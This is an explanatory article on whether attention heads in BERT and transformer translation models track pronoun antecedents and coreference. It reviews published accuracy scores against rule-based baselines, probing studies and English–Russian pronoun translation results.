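# Coreference and anaphora tracking by attention heads in BERT and translation models

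## What coreference is, and how an attention head could track it

Coreference is the relation between words or phrases in a text that refer to the same thing. Readers work it out when they connect "she", "it" or "the company" with someone or something mentioned earlier. Software that translates text or answers questions about it must do the same. For decades programmers wrote explicit rules for this, but neural language models contain no such rules. Most of these models now use the transformer architecture, whose layers contain many attention heads, small units that set how much each word draws on the others. In some transformers, certain heads seem to connect pronouns with the words they stand for. Researchers have asked how often those heads connect a pronoun with the right word, and whether the model would get its pronouns wrong without them.

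### Mentions, antecedents and clues

A sentence from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, is enough to introduce the vocabulary: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The phrases "the chicken" and "the road" and the pronoun "it" are mentions, meaning that each refers to something. "It" corefers with "the chicken", and since "the chicken" comes earlier, it is the antecedent of "it". Change "tired" to "wide" and the antecedent becomes "the road". A mention of several words also has a main word, here "chicken" or "road". (Grammarians call that word the head of the phrase, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

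Anaphora is a related idea, in which one expression depends on an earlier one for its interpretation. Coreference and anaphora often occur together, as with "it" and "the chicken", but Manning's Stanford lecture *Coreference Resolution* gives examples of each without the other. If a text says "Barack Obama" and later "Obama", the two names corefer, but a reader can understand the second on its own. If a text mentions a concert and then "the tickets", the tickets depend on the concert for their interpretation but are a different thing. The difference matters for scoring because a program can link many repeated names just by matching their spelling, but it can't link "it" to "the chicken" that way.

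The coreference chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes the usual clues to a pronoun's antecedent. A pronoun generally agrees with its antecedent in number, person and gender. Recent mentions are more likely antecedents than distant ones, and subjects are more likely than objects. Syntax rules out some candidates. In "Janet bought her a bottle of fish sauce", "her" can't be Janet, while "herself" would have to be. The verb can also affect which antecedent is more likely. A following "he" usually means John after "John telephoned Bill", but Bill after "John criticized Bill".

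Most of these clues don't help with the chicken sentence. Both nouns are singular and take "it", so agreement eliminates neither. Recency favours the road, but grammatical role favours the chicken. Only knowledge of the world settles the question, since animals get tired and roads have widths. Pairs of sentences like this, where changing one word changes the antecedent, are called Winograd problems, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Another difficulty is that many pronouns have no antecedent, as in "it is raining". Jurafsky and Martin estimate that such cases make up between a quarter and a half of all uses of "it".

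### Inside an attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, in which each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, so if the vector for "it" contains information specific to the chicken, attention heads must have carried that information there, possibly in several hops and through several heads.

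A single head works as follows. It multiplies the vector of each token by three matrices, which the model learned in training, and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents a token as the one whose vector the head is updating. The key represents a token as a possible source. The value holds the content that the head would take from that source. For token *i*, the head compares its query with the key of every token *j*, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

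$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product of query and key is large when the two vectors match. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, keeps these scores from growing so large that training stalls. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to one. When researchers write that "it" attends to "chicken", they mean that the weight $\alpha$ from "it" to "chicken" is high. A final matrix maps $o_i$ back to the full width of the model, and the layer adds the result to token *i*'s existing vector.

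Here is the arithmetic for three of the words, "chicken", "road" and "it", with invented numbers. Each key has four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the query of "it" is (2, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query of "it" | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chicken | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| road | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
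| it | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

"It" attends mostly to "chicken". Suppose each value has two entries, the first high for animals and the second high for surfaces, with (3, 0) for "chicken", (0, 3) for "road" and (1, 1) for "it". The weighted sum is (2.57, 0.38), so the head adds mostly information about an animal to "it".

The example leaves out where the query came from. The word "it" could refer to the chicken or the road, and the word that settles which is "tired", later in the sentence. An earlier layer must therefore have moved information from "tired" into the vector for "it", which is possible only if tokens can attend to the right as well as to the left. In a strictly left-to-right model, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the vector for "it" may have to keep aspects of both nouns.

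### BERT and the translation model

Each token in BERT can attend to the tokens both before and after it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model at Google on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters. In the main training task, the model fills in missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, leaves the other 10% unchanged, and adjusts the model to predict the originals. BERT is also trained to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

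BERT's training doesn't label which mentions corefer, but the task of filling in hidden words could encourage a model to track them. If the hidden word is "her" in a sentence about Victoria Chen's pay, a model that has connected the gap to "Victoria" will predict the word better than one that has not. The same is true when the hidden word is the second occurrence of a name. However, training rewards a correct prediction just as much when it comes from a statistical shortcut.

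BERT-base has 144 heads, which researchers refer to by layer and number. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) singled out head 5-4 (head 4 of layer 5) for coreference.

The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues was built for translation and has two halves. An encoder of six layers reads the source sentence, and a decoder of six layers writes the translation one token at a time. BERT is essentially a larger encoder without a decoder. With eight heads in each attention block, the base translation model also happens to have 144 heads, but they are of three kinds:

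- Encoder attention connects source words with one another. A head here could link English "it" to "chicken".
- Cross-attention runs from the decoder to the encoder's output. At the point where the model is about to write a German pronoun, a head here could draw on English "chicken".
- Decoder attention connects the translation so far with itself, and only backwards. A head here could draw on *Huhn*, the German word for "chicken" that the model has already written.

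### Why translation rewards finding the antecedent

English uses "it" for both chickens and roads, but in German the pronoun is *es*, *sie* or *er*, depending on the grammatical gender of the noun it refers to (*Challenges in Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, 2023). *Huhn* (chicken) is neuter and *Straße* (road) is feminine, so a translator of the chicken sentence has to write *es* if "it" is tired and *sie* if "it" is wide. French requires a similar choice between *il* and *elle*.

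In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) note that the English "it" can be translated into Russian as a masculine, feminine, neuter or plural pronoun. They also note that Russian verbs agree in gender with their subjects, as adjectives do with pronouns in certain frequent constructions. A wrong pronoun can therefore make other words wrong too. Translation models are trained to give high probability to each next word of a human translation, and Voita and colleagues argue that in Russian this objective alone rewards a model enough for getting pronouns right. Often the antecedent is in an earlier sentence, so a system that translates one sentence at a time has no access to it. Context-aware systems, such as Voita and colleagues' English–Russian model, also read neighbouring sentences.

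The objective directly rewards only the right gender. The Russian words for chicken and road, *kuritsa* and *doroga*, are both feminine, so a model that picked the wrong noun would still write the right pronoun. A model can also get some pronouns right by guessing. In the film subtitles used in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018), "it" is aligned with the German *es* roughly 30% of the time, which makes *er* and *sie* harder to learn. The test set has 4,000 examples of each pronoun, so always choosing the same one scores only a third.

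### The pictures of 2017

The idea that particular heads might track coreference goes back to the paper that introduced the transformer. In an appendix, Vaswani and colleagues plotted attention from the word "its" for two heads in layer 5 of the six-layer encoder. The attention was sharply focused, and they described the heads in the caption as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution".

In August, Uszkoreit (2017) showed something similar in *Transformer*, a Google blog post, for a model translating English into French. Like the chicken pair, his two sentences used "it" for different things, an animal in one and a street in the other. One of the eight heads attended from "it" to both nouns, and how strongly it attended to each changed with the meaning of "it". The model also translated both sentences correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not. Uszkoreit wrote that visualizing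 the attention gave some insight into how the network had made its decision.

Both examples were only illustrations. Nobody had measured how often the heads attended to the right antecedent over a body of text, or compared them with a simple rule such as "take the nearest noun". This is a serious gap because a transformer has dozens of heads, and in any one sentence a few of them are likely to attend to the right word by chance.

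### Three claims about a head

A good score would only support the claim that the head attends to the antecedent. It would not show that the head passes on useful information about the antecedent, or that the model's output depends on that head. Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others.

Attending to a token is separate from passing on information about it, because the weights come from queries and keys, while the content comes from values. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe heads as moving information between tokens, and show that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes and how it writes it. In the toy example, if the value of "chicken" is shrunk from (3, 0) to (0.1, 0) and nothing else changes, "it" still attends to "chicken" with weight 0.844, but the contribution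 from "chicken" now has a length of 0.08, against 0.34 from "road". *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring this length, which is the length of the value vector after transformation and weighting, instead of the weight alone. Length still measures only the amount passed on, so a long vector could encode the position of "chicken" in the sentence and nothing about its gender.

A head can also collect information about a word without attending to it, because by the upper layers a token's vector contains information from many other tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly irrelevant "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia, the country the passage was about, into the vector of that "a". A count of attention to antecedents would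 miss a head that got an antecedent's gender from an intermediate token like this.

Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish, and attention weights can't establish it. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. They also calculated that slightly increasing or decreasing that attention would hardly change BERT's predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions. They argue that researchers have to intervene, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and see what changes.

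The effects of removing a head can also be hard to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little. Kadem and Zheng warn that both will then look unimportant, even though the model needs one of them. A large effect can mislead too, since one head may have several jobs. Luger and colleagues describe a head that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. If switching off a supposed coreference head makes the model worse at handling pronouns, the cause may be the loss of another job the head was doing in the same sentence.

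## Scoring BERT's heads against annotated text and rule-based resolvers

To measure how often a head attends to the right antecedent, researchers need text in which people have marked the antecedents. For English they mostly use OntoNotes, about a million words of news, magazine articles, broadcasts, conversations, web pages and the New Testament. A 2012 competition used its coreference annotation as test material, so papers often call it CoNLL-2012. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on this text and treated each of its 144 heads as a coreference resolver, without further training. For each word they tested, they took the other word the head attended to most as the predicted antecedent. The best head, 5-4, picked a correct antecedent 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a program with four hand-written rules.

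### From attention weights to an accuracy

BERT's attention weights connect tokens, but annotators mark words, and BERT splits about 8% of the words in the data Clark and colleagues used into several tokens. To get weights between words, they added up the attention going to a split word's tokens and averaged the attention coming from them, which keeps the weights from each word adding up to one. Suppose BERT splits "bakery" into two tokens. If "shop" attends to them with weights 0.3 and 0.2, the weight from "shop" to "bakery" is 0.5. If they attend to "shop" with weights 0.3 and 0.1, the weight from "bakery" to "shop" is 0.2.

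Since a mention can have several words, the scoring uses only its main word. In symbols:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w \neq h(m)} \alpha_{h(m),w} \in \{h(a) : a \in A(m)\}\Big]$$

*M* is the set of mentions that corefer with something earlier, *h(m)* is the main word of mention *m*, and *A(m)* is the set of its antecedents. The bracket is 1 if the most-attended word is the main word of any antecedent, and 0 otherwise. Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's special markers at the start and end of a text and cut every document to 128 tokens to save memory.

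The same method gives much higher scores for some grammatical relations. Head 8-10, for instance, correctly links direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for a baseline that always picks the word two places to the left. Coreference is harder partly because coreferring words are usually further apart.

### Three simple rivals

Clark and colleagues compared the heads with three programs that anyone could write in an afternoon. One picks the nearest mention. Another picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The third, modelled on a larger 2011 system by Lee and colleagues, works through four rules in order:

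1. Look for a mention with exactly the same words.
2. Look for a mention with the same main word.
3. Look for a mention that agrees in number, gender and person.
4. Accept any mention.

The program stops at the first rule that any mention satisfies. If several mentions satisfy that rule, it picks the nearest one. The order of the rules matters because an exact repetition is better evidence than agreement alone.

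Here is an invented text to run them on: "Anna opened a bakery. A local bank lent Anna the money, but the shop failed, and she told the bank." OntoNotes marks only mentions that corefer with another mention, and nothing else in the text refers to the money, so "the money" would not be a candidate. Four of the remaining mentions have an antecedent.

| Mention | Nearest mention | Same main word | Four rules |
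| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna (second) | a local bank: wrong | Anna: right | Anna: right, by rule 1 |
| the shop | Anna: wrong | none | a local bank: wrong, by rule 3 |
| she | the shop: wrong | none | Anna: right, by rule 3 |
| the bank | she: wrong | a local bank: right | a local bank: right, by rule 2 |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The rules fail on "the shop" because they contain no information about word meanings. Both the bank and the bakery are singular and neuter, and the bank is nearer.

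### Head 5-4's scores

The three programs rank in the same order on the real data. Clark and colleagues also broke the scores down by type of mention, including nominal mentions, which are phrases built on a common noun, such as "the shop".

| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Nominal mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
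| Four rules | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Head 5-4 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

Head 5-4 is 13 points better than matching main words and 4 points worse than the rules. It comes closest to the rules on nominal mentions. Clark and colleagues suggest that it may be able to match synonyms, such as "the shop" and "a bakery", and they show an example of such a match, but they didn't test the idea separately. The table supports part of it, because the head must have been right where matching main words was wrong on at least 18% of nominal mentions (58 minus 40). Some of those could be synonyms, or they could be cases where two different things share a main word and the head picked the right one.

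The head trails the rules by the widest margin on pronouns, which matter most for anaphora. Matching main words gets 47% of pronouns right without identifying whom they refer to. A pronoun and a name never share a main word, but a text about one man often has "he" in sentence after sentence, and each "he" is a correct antecedent for the next.

### How fair is the comparison?

The last point follows from the scoring rule, which favours every method in the table by counting any correct antecedent. The tenth mention of a person, for example, has nine right answers. Clark and colleagues don't report how many of head 5-4's correct answers for pronouns were just earlier pronouns. This would matter for translation, because a head that attends from one English "it" to another can get the gender of the German noun only if an earlier head has already stored information about that noun in the vector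 for the other "it".

OntoNotes also contains many easy cases. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mind the GAP* that it has far more mentions that string matching can resolve than ambiguous pronouns, so an overall score hides how well a system handles the ambiguous ones. Cutting the documents at 128 tokens also leaves only their openings, where few people and things have appeared yet and no antecedent is far away.

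It is less clear which words were candidates for the head's answer. Clark and colleagues describe the prediction step once for all their tests, and there the answer is the most-attended word in the whole passage. Head 5-4 would then have had perhaps a hundred candidates, including verbs and prepositions, while its rivals selected only among marked mentions. BERT's heads can also attend to later mentions, which aren't antecedents. If the coreference test worked this way, 65% is a better result than it looks next to 69%, but neither the paper nor the released code confirms that it did. The README for the code, *attention analysis*, covers the syntax tests and the general analysis of attention, and Clark and colleagues promise there to add the coreference part "soon".

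The paper also doesn't state whether they picked head 5-4 on the same documents that gave the 65%. If they did, the score is somewhat too high, since the best of 144 heads on any sample is partly the luckiest one. I would not expect much inflation from this

 alone. With 1,000 scored mentions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The choice of head does, however, affect what the 65% should be compared with. A single head picking at random would be wrong nearly always, but the best of 144 random heads might do quite well.

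### The same test on other models and texts

Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, ran that control. They repeated the test on BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model trained on more text), and a RoBERTa with random weights, and reported the best head of each. Their scoring was slightly more lenient because a head only had to attend most to any one token of the antecedent.

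| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Nominal mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 66% | 72% | 73% | 48% |
| Best head, untrained RoBERTa | 50% | 47% | 60% | 41% |
| Best head, BERT-base | 70% | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Best head, RoBERTa-base | 74% | 74% | 76% | 71% |

The untrained network scores 50% overall, and its scores for each type of mention are close to what Clark and colleagues got by matching main words (47%, 67% and 40%). This may be because two copies of a word enter the network with nearly the same vector, so a few of the many random heads happen to give identical words a high weight. Training would then account for about 20 of BERT's 70 points.

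In this version, BERT's best head beats the rules by 4 points, whereas in the original it lost by 4. Small differences in scoring and in how the rules are written seem to be enough to change which scores higher overall. In both versions, BERT's best head does worse than the rules on pronouns. RoBERTa's best head does slightly better than the rules.

Deshpande and Narasimhan also trained their own RoBERTa models, some with an extra penalty that guided heads towards fixed patterns, such as attending to the next token or the first one. The best head scored 68% in the ordinary model, 28% when half the heads were guided, and 21% when all of them were, far below the untrained network. Yet both guided models predicted hidden words better, with losses of 2.29 and 2.31 against 2.47 (lower is better). A model can therefore do well at BERT's main training task without any single head that finds antecedents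 in ordinary text. Several heads could still track coreference together. The loss is a weak test of this because it averages over all sorts of words, most of which don't depend on an antecedent.

Webster and colleagues provide a harder test with their GAP corpus, which has 8,908 pairs of a pronoun and a name from Wikipedia passages where two people of the same gender are possible antecedents. String matching and gender agreement therefore help little. For each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–German translation model, they picked the name with the strongest attention between it and the pronoun, choosing from the names that a language tool had found in the passage. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds.

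The best head scored 55.0, compared with 41.5 for random choice and 46.4 for picking the nearest name. A full-sized rule-based resolver related to Clark and colleagues' four rules scored only 50.5, partly because it often declined to answer. Another simple rule did much better than the head, scoring 65.2. It picks the nearest name that is a subject if the pronoun is a subject, and likewise for objects. The head still got 13.4% of the examples right where that rule got them wrong, so it was picking up something other than grammatical role. Webster and colleagues noticed that different trained models had different coreference heads, so a head's number is meaningful only within one model.

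BERT does better on the same corpus. *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, a Stanford student report by Suresb, compared all 144 heads on GAP's validation data. The best, head 11 of layer 9, slightly outdid the grammatical-role rule on the test set's ambiguous pronouns, with an F1 of 68.6 against 66.9. This is a different head from 5-4, which suggests that the "coreference head" depends on the kind of text and the scoring method. The two best heads tended to get different examples right. Adding up the attention of every head in the last layer gave an F1 of only 27.9.

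All of these tests use English. *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* applies a similar approach to a Chinese model and finds results like the English ones, but for grammatical relations rather than coreference.

### Why 65% is not a score for coreference resolution

A full resolver starts from plain text and has to find the mentions, decide which of them have an antecedent, and group the ones that refer to the same thing. Measuring antecedent selection accuracy skips the first two steps and doesn't check the third.

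In the bakery example, a resolver would also have to detect that "the money" refers back to nothing. A head has no obvious way to do this, since some word always gets the most attention. The same goes for "it" in "it is raining". Grouping also lets errors spread. Once the rules have linked "the shop" to "a local bank", they put the shop, the bank and everything later linked to either of them in one group, and the bakery is left on its own.

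A 2015 neural resolver by Wiseman and colleagues has been scored both ways. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, it selects a correct antecedent 83% of the time, though on uncut documents and with a different way of finding mentions. For full resolution, it scores 63.4 in the results collected by Joshi, Levy and colleagues (2019) in *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, a separate work from Suresb's report of the same title. That score is an average of three F1 scores, based roughly on links, individual mentions and whole groups. The two scales are clearly different, but the twenty-point gap can't be used to convert head 5-4's 65% into a full-resolution score.

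Finding the mentions is a good part of the difficulty of coreference resolution. Soraluze, Arregi and colleagues (2019) adapted Stanford's resolver to Basque in *EUSKOR*, and its score rose by 11.5 points when they supplied the correct mentions.

### What trained systems get out of BERT

Joshi and colleagues took BERT as a starting point and trained the whole model further on OntoNotes. Their resolver considers spans of text, meaning any short run of words that might be a mention, and scores each pair of spans *x* and *y*:

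$$s(x,y) = s_m(x) + s_m(y) + s_c(x,y)$$

The first two terms measure how likely each span is to be a mention, and the third measures how likely the two spans are to corefer if both are mentions. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities over possible antecedents. Mentions are found and linked in a single calculation, so training can improve both steps together.

This resolver averages 73.9 on the full task with BERT-base and 76.9 with BERT-large. The BERT-base version does much worse on long documents, scoring 80.6 on development documents of up to 128 tokens but 69.9 on those over 1,152 tokens. The evaluation of head 5-4 used only short passages.

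On GAP, which allows a more direct comparison with a single head, the BERT-base resolver has an F1 of 82.8, about 14 points above Suresb's best head. These results are from 2019, and a variant called SpanBERT raised the OntoNotes average to 79.6 that same year, so the gap between one head and the best trained resolvers has probably grown since. Joshi and colleagues still found many errors, especially with pronouns in conversations and with paraphrases that require world knowledge, such as "the Royals" for Prince Charles and his wife.

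A trained resolver can find a mention's antecedent from context alone, without seeing the mention itself. *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?* (2021) tests a resolver on hidden mentions, which rules out string matching, and reports a precision of 0.81 where the hidden mention was a pronoun, 0.71 for proper names and 0.66 for full noun phrases.

Because this kind of training changes BERT, the extra ability could come from OntoNotes rather than from BERT's original training. Researchers therefore use probes, small classifiers that they train on a model's vectors while leaving the model unchanged. If a probe can predict whether two mentions corefer, the vectors must contain much of the information needed.

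Kahardipraja, Vyshnevska and Loáiciga (2020), in *Exploring Span Representations in Neural Coreference Resolution*, used a probe to predict whether two mentions corefer. The probe was 90.4% accurate on vectors from the original BERT-base and 92.9% accurate on vectors from the version that Joshi and colleagues trained further on coreference. Most of the information the probe used was therefore present before any training on coreference. Replacing one of the two vectors with a random one lowered accuracy to 64.8%, which makes it unlikely that the probe's own capacity to learn the task explains its results.

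However, the 90% is not comparable with head 5-4's 65%, because picking one antecedent from a passage is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. The yes-or-no test had equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50%, and its wrong pairs were drawn at random, so many were probably easy to reject.

*Probing for Referential Information in Language Models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020) set a task closer to Clark and colleagues'. The probe had to find a pronoun's antecedent among the previous 60 tokens, and any token of any antecedent counted as correct. The model was Transformer-XL, which reads only from left to right. Picking the token whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's scored 48.5%, worse than picking the nearest token of the same form (61.3%). A single added layer, trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, reached 75.9%.

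This is probably the best guide to interpreting head 5-4's score. With a little training, the probe recovered much more information about antecedents from the vectors than raw similarity did. A head's attention weights are likewise one fixed way of comparing vectors, which BERT learned for its training task, so the model may still have the information even if a head scores badly. The probe also favored easy answers. Of its choices that were mentions, 59% were pronouns, and it was right on 82.6% of those, against 62.3% when it chose part of a noun phrase.

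### Bridging: when the two things are different

None of the tests so far separates tracking reference from noticing that two words are alike. Bridging, the link between "the tickets" and an earlier concert or "the door" and an earlier "house", comes closer to separating them. The two expressions usually share no words and needn't agree grammatically, so neither string matching nor agreement helps to connect them.

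Pandit and Hou (2021) looked for bridging relations in BERT-base in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*. They used ISNotes, a corpus of news text with 663 bridging expressions, 622 of which have a noun phrase as antecedent. For each of the 144 heads, they measured how much attention went from the main word of the bridging expression to the main word of its antecedent, and the reverse, excluding special markers.

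The upper layers attended to these pairs the most. Six heads did so fairly consistently: 5-1, 9-12, 11-3, 12-2, 12-3 and 12-4. Head 5-4 was not among them. As more sentences came between the two expressions, attention dropped overall and nearly disappeared in the lower layers. This limits what these heads could contribute, although 77% of the antecedents in ISNotes are in the same sentence as the anaphor or one of the two before it.

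Pandit and Hou then found that the six heads did well on pairs with closely related meanings, such as "basement" and "house", or "infection" and "disease". The heads did badly where a reader needs context or world knowledge, for example to connect "a consultant" with Delmed, a company that makes a dialysis solution. This looks more like associating words than tracking who or what a text is about. It also fits Clark and colleagues' guess about synonyms, because a head that responds to related meanings would link "shop" to "bakery" whether or not they were the same place.

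As a second test, Pandit and Hou used BERT's own training task. They inserted "of" and a blank after the bridging expression, as in "seventeen percent of ___", and used BERT to score each earlier mention as a filler. With about 22 candidates from nearby sentences and the start of the document, the correct one scored highest 31.6% of the time. Choosing by the combined attention of the six heads gave 20.2% on the same 531 examples, and random guessing would give about 5%. Pandit and Hou suggest that the other heads, though weak individually, may be useful in combination.

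There is another explanation for at least part of the difference. The word "of" is a strong hint that was not available to the heads. In a version with all earlier mentions as candidates, accuracy was 26.4% with "of" and 12.2% without it. Much of the success also didn't depend on the surrounding text. Given only the bridging expression, "of" and the blank, BERT was right 17.2% of the time, presumably because some fillers are more natural than others after "chairman of" or "door of".

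Context did improve accuracy, from 17.2% with none to 22.8% with the sentence containing the bridging expression and 27.8% with the antecedent's sentence as well. When Pandit and Hou shuffled the surrounding words, accuracy fell to 10.9%, lower than with no context. A system built for bridging reaches 50.1% on the full set of 663 expressions, while the best fill-in result without training for bridging, from the large version of RoBERTa, is 28.1% on the same set.

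## Comparing a translation model's attention with human judgements of reference

The Russian translation of "It has 48 columns" begins *u nego* if "it" stands for a masculine or neuter noun, *u neyo* for a feminine noun and *u nikh* for a plural one. Voita and colleagues used this example in a talk about their English–Russian model, which uses the previous sentence to help select the right translation. After training the model, they checked which word in the previous sentence "it" attended to most. In 72% of the examples, that word belonged to the antecedent that human readers had marked. A Stanford coreference resolver found the antecedent in 77% of the same examples, and a rule that always picks the last noun found it in 54%.

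### One entrance for the previous sentence

Voita and colleagues started from the six-layer transformer of Vaswani and colleagues and changed only the encoder. They added a context encoder, which processes the previous sentence separately. Its first five layers share their parameters with the main encoder, because two fully separate encoders did badly in early trials. A special marker at the start of the context sentence distinguishes it from the sentence to translate.

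The two sentences meet in the sixth layer of the main encoder. Each source word attends to its own sentence as usual, which gives a vector $s_i$, and also to the output of the context encoder, which gives a vector $c_i$. A gate then mixes the two:

$$g_i = \sigma\big(W_g\,[s_i, c_i] + b_g\big) \qquad\qquad z_i = g_i \odot s_i + (1-g_i)\odot c_i$$

The model learns $W_g$ and $b_g$ in training. The function $\sigma$ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, so $g_i$ holds one proportion for each entry of the vectors. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. If an entry is 0.2 in $s_i$ and 1.0 in $c_i$, and its gate is 0.75, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4. With a gate of 1, the previous sentence would contribute nothing to that entry.

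This design makes the model easier to study than BERT, where information can pass between two words in any of 12 layers. The previous sentence can influence the translation only through one attention layer and its gate. No further encoder attention follows, so any information from the previous sentence that is added to the vector for "it" stays in that vector until the decoder attends to it.

Most of the attention to the previous sentence goes to the markers at its start and end rather than to its words. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model does this when it has nothing to take from the context, and they leave the markers out of their analysis. Their explanation is plausible, but by the sixth layer a marker's vector could contain information about the whole sentence, including its nouns, and they didn't test for this.

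### Translation quality with and without context

Voita and colleagues trained the model on 2 million pairs of English and Russian film subtitles. The context was the previous subtitle sentence, if it appeared within seven seconds of the current one. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Model | BLEU |
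| --- | --- |
| No context | 29.46 |
| Previous sentence joined to the source, one encoder | 29.53 |
| Previous sentence read by a separate context encoder | 30.14 |
| Next sentence read by a separate context encoder | 29.31 |
| Trained with the previous sentence in the context encoder, tested with a random one | 29.69 |

Giving the model the previous sentence as context raises the score by about 0.7 points, while giving it the next sentence doesn't help. Voita and colleagues argue that both sentences should reveal the topic about equally well, but that antecedents are usually in the earlier one. They therefore take the difference as a first sign that the model uses context for things like pronouns rather than for topic.

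A gain of 0.7 is small, but most sentences don't contain a pronoun whose translation depends on the previous sentence. To find sentences that do, the researchers ran Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, which includes coreference resolvers, on a large set of subtitles held out of training. CoreNLP linked "it" to something in the previous sentence in 11,128 cases, and there the gain was 1.2 points. In 6,604 of these, the antecedent was itself a pronoun, which is usually little help in choosing a gender. In the other 4,524, the antecedent was a noun, and the gain rose to 2.2 points.

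Voita and colleagues then split the noun cases by the form that the human translator had chosen for "it".

| Russian form of "it" | No context | With context | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine | 26.9 | 27.2 | +0.3 |
| Feminine | 21.8 | 26.6 | +4.8 |
| Neuter | 22.1 | 24.0 | +1.9 |
| Plural | 18.2 | 22.5 | +4.3 |

Without context, the model tends to make "it" masculine, the most frequent choice. This default is already right in the masculine cases, so context has little to add there, and it is wrong in the feminine ones. If context had only made the model choose feminine forms more often, regardless of the noun, the masculine score should have dropped. It rose slightly instead, so the model was probably choosing the gender case by case. (The four groups add up to 6,915 examples rather than 4,524, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

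BLEU compares whole sentences, so these gains don't measure how many pronouns were translated correctly. They also include improvements in the verbs and adjectives that agree with the pronoun. Because the gains don't show where the information came from, Voita and colleagues examined the attention weights.

### Which words look back

Among words that occurred at least ten times in the test set, "it" attended most to the words of the previous sentence, with an average total weight of 0.376. "Yours", "you" and "I" were also in the top ten. The Russian for "you" depends on number and politeness. "I" has only one translation, but a past-tense verb after it has to match the speaker's gender.

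"Yes", "yeah" and "well" were also in the top ten, though their translation doesn't depend on an antecedent. They dropped out when Voita and colleagues ignored the first word of each sentence. Words near the start of a sentence generally attend more to the context. So do words in short sentences, but short sentences didn't gain noticeably more BLEU from context than long ones. The amount of attention is therefore a poor guide to how much the context helps, and a high average for "it" doesn't show that the attention goes to the right word.

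### Agreement with CoreNLP

The next test compared the word that received the most attention from the pronoun with the antecedent that CoreNLP had found. Voita and colleagues kept only antecedents that contained a single noun, typically a phrase like "my heart". They took the word in the previous sentence with the highest attention, leaving out markers and punctuation, and counted a match if that word was anywhere in the phrase, so "my" would count as well as "heart". For comparison, they picked a random noun, the first noun or the last noun of the previous sentence.

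| Pronoun | Previous sentence | Random noun | First noun | Last noun | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| it | any | 69% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| you | any | 76% | 85% | 71% | 80% |
| I | any | 74% | 81% | 73% | 78% |
| it | several nouns | 40% | 36% | 52% | 58% |
| you | several nouns | 42% | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| I | several nouns | 39% | 56% | 35% | 62% |

Across all the examples for "it", choosing the word with the highest attention is no more accurate than choosing a random noun, and slightly less accurate than choosing the last noun. Voita and colleagues explain that most of the context sentences have only one noun, so any rule that picks a noun will be right in those sentences, whereas the highest attention can go to a verb or an adjective.

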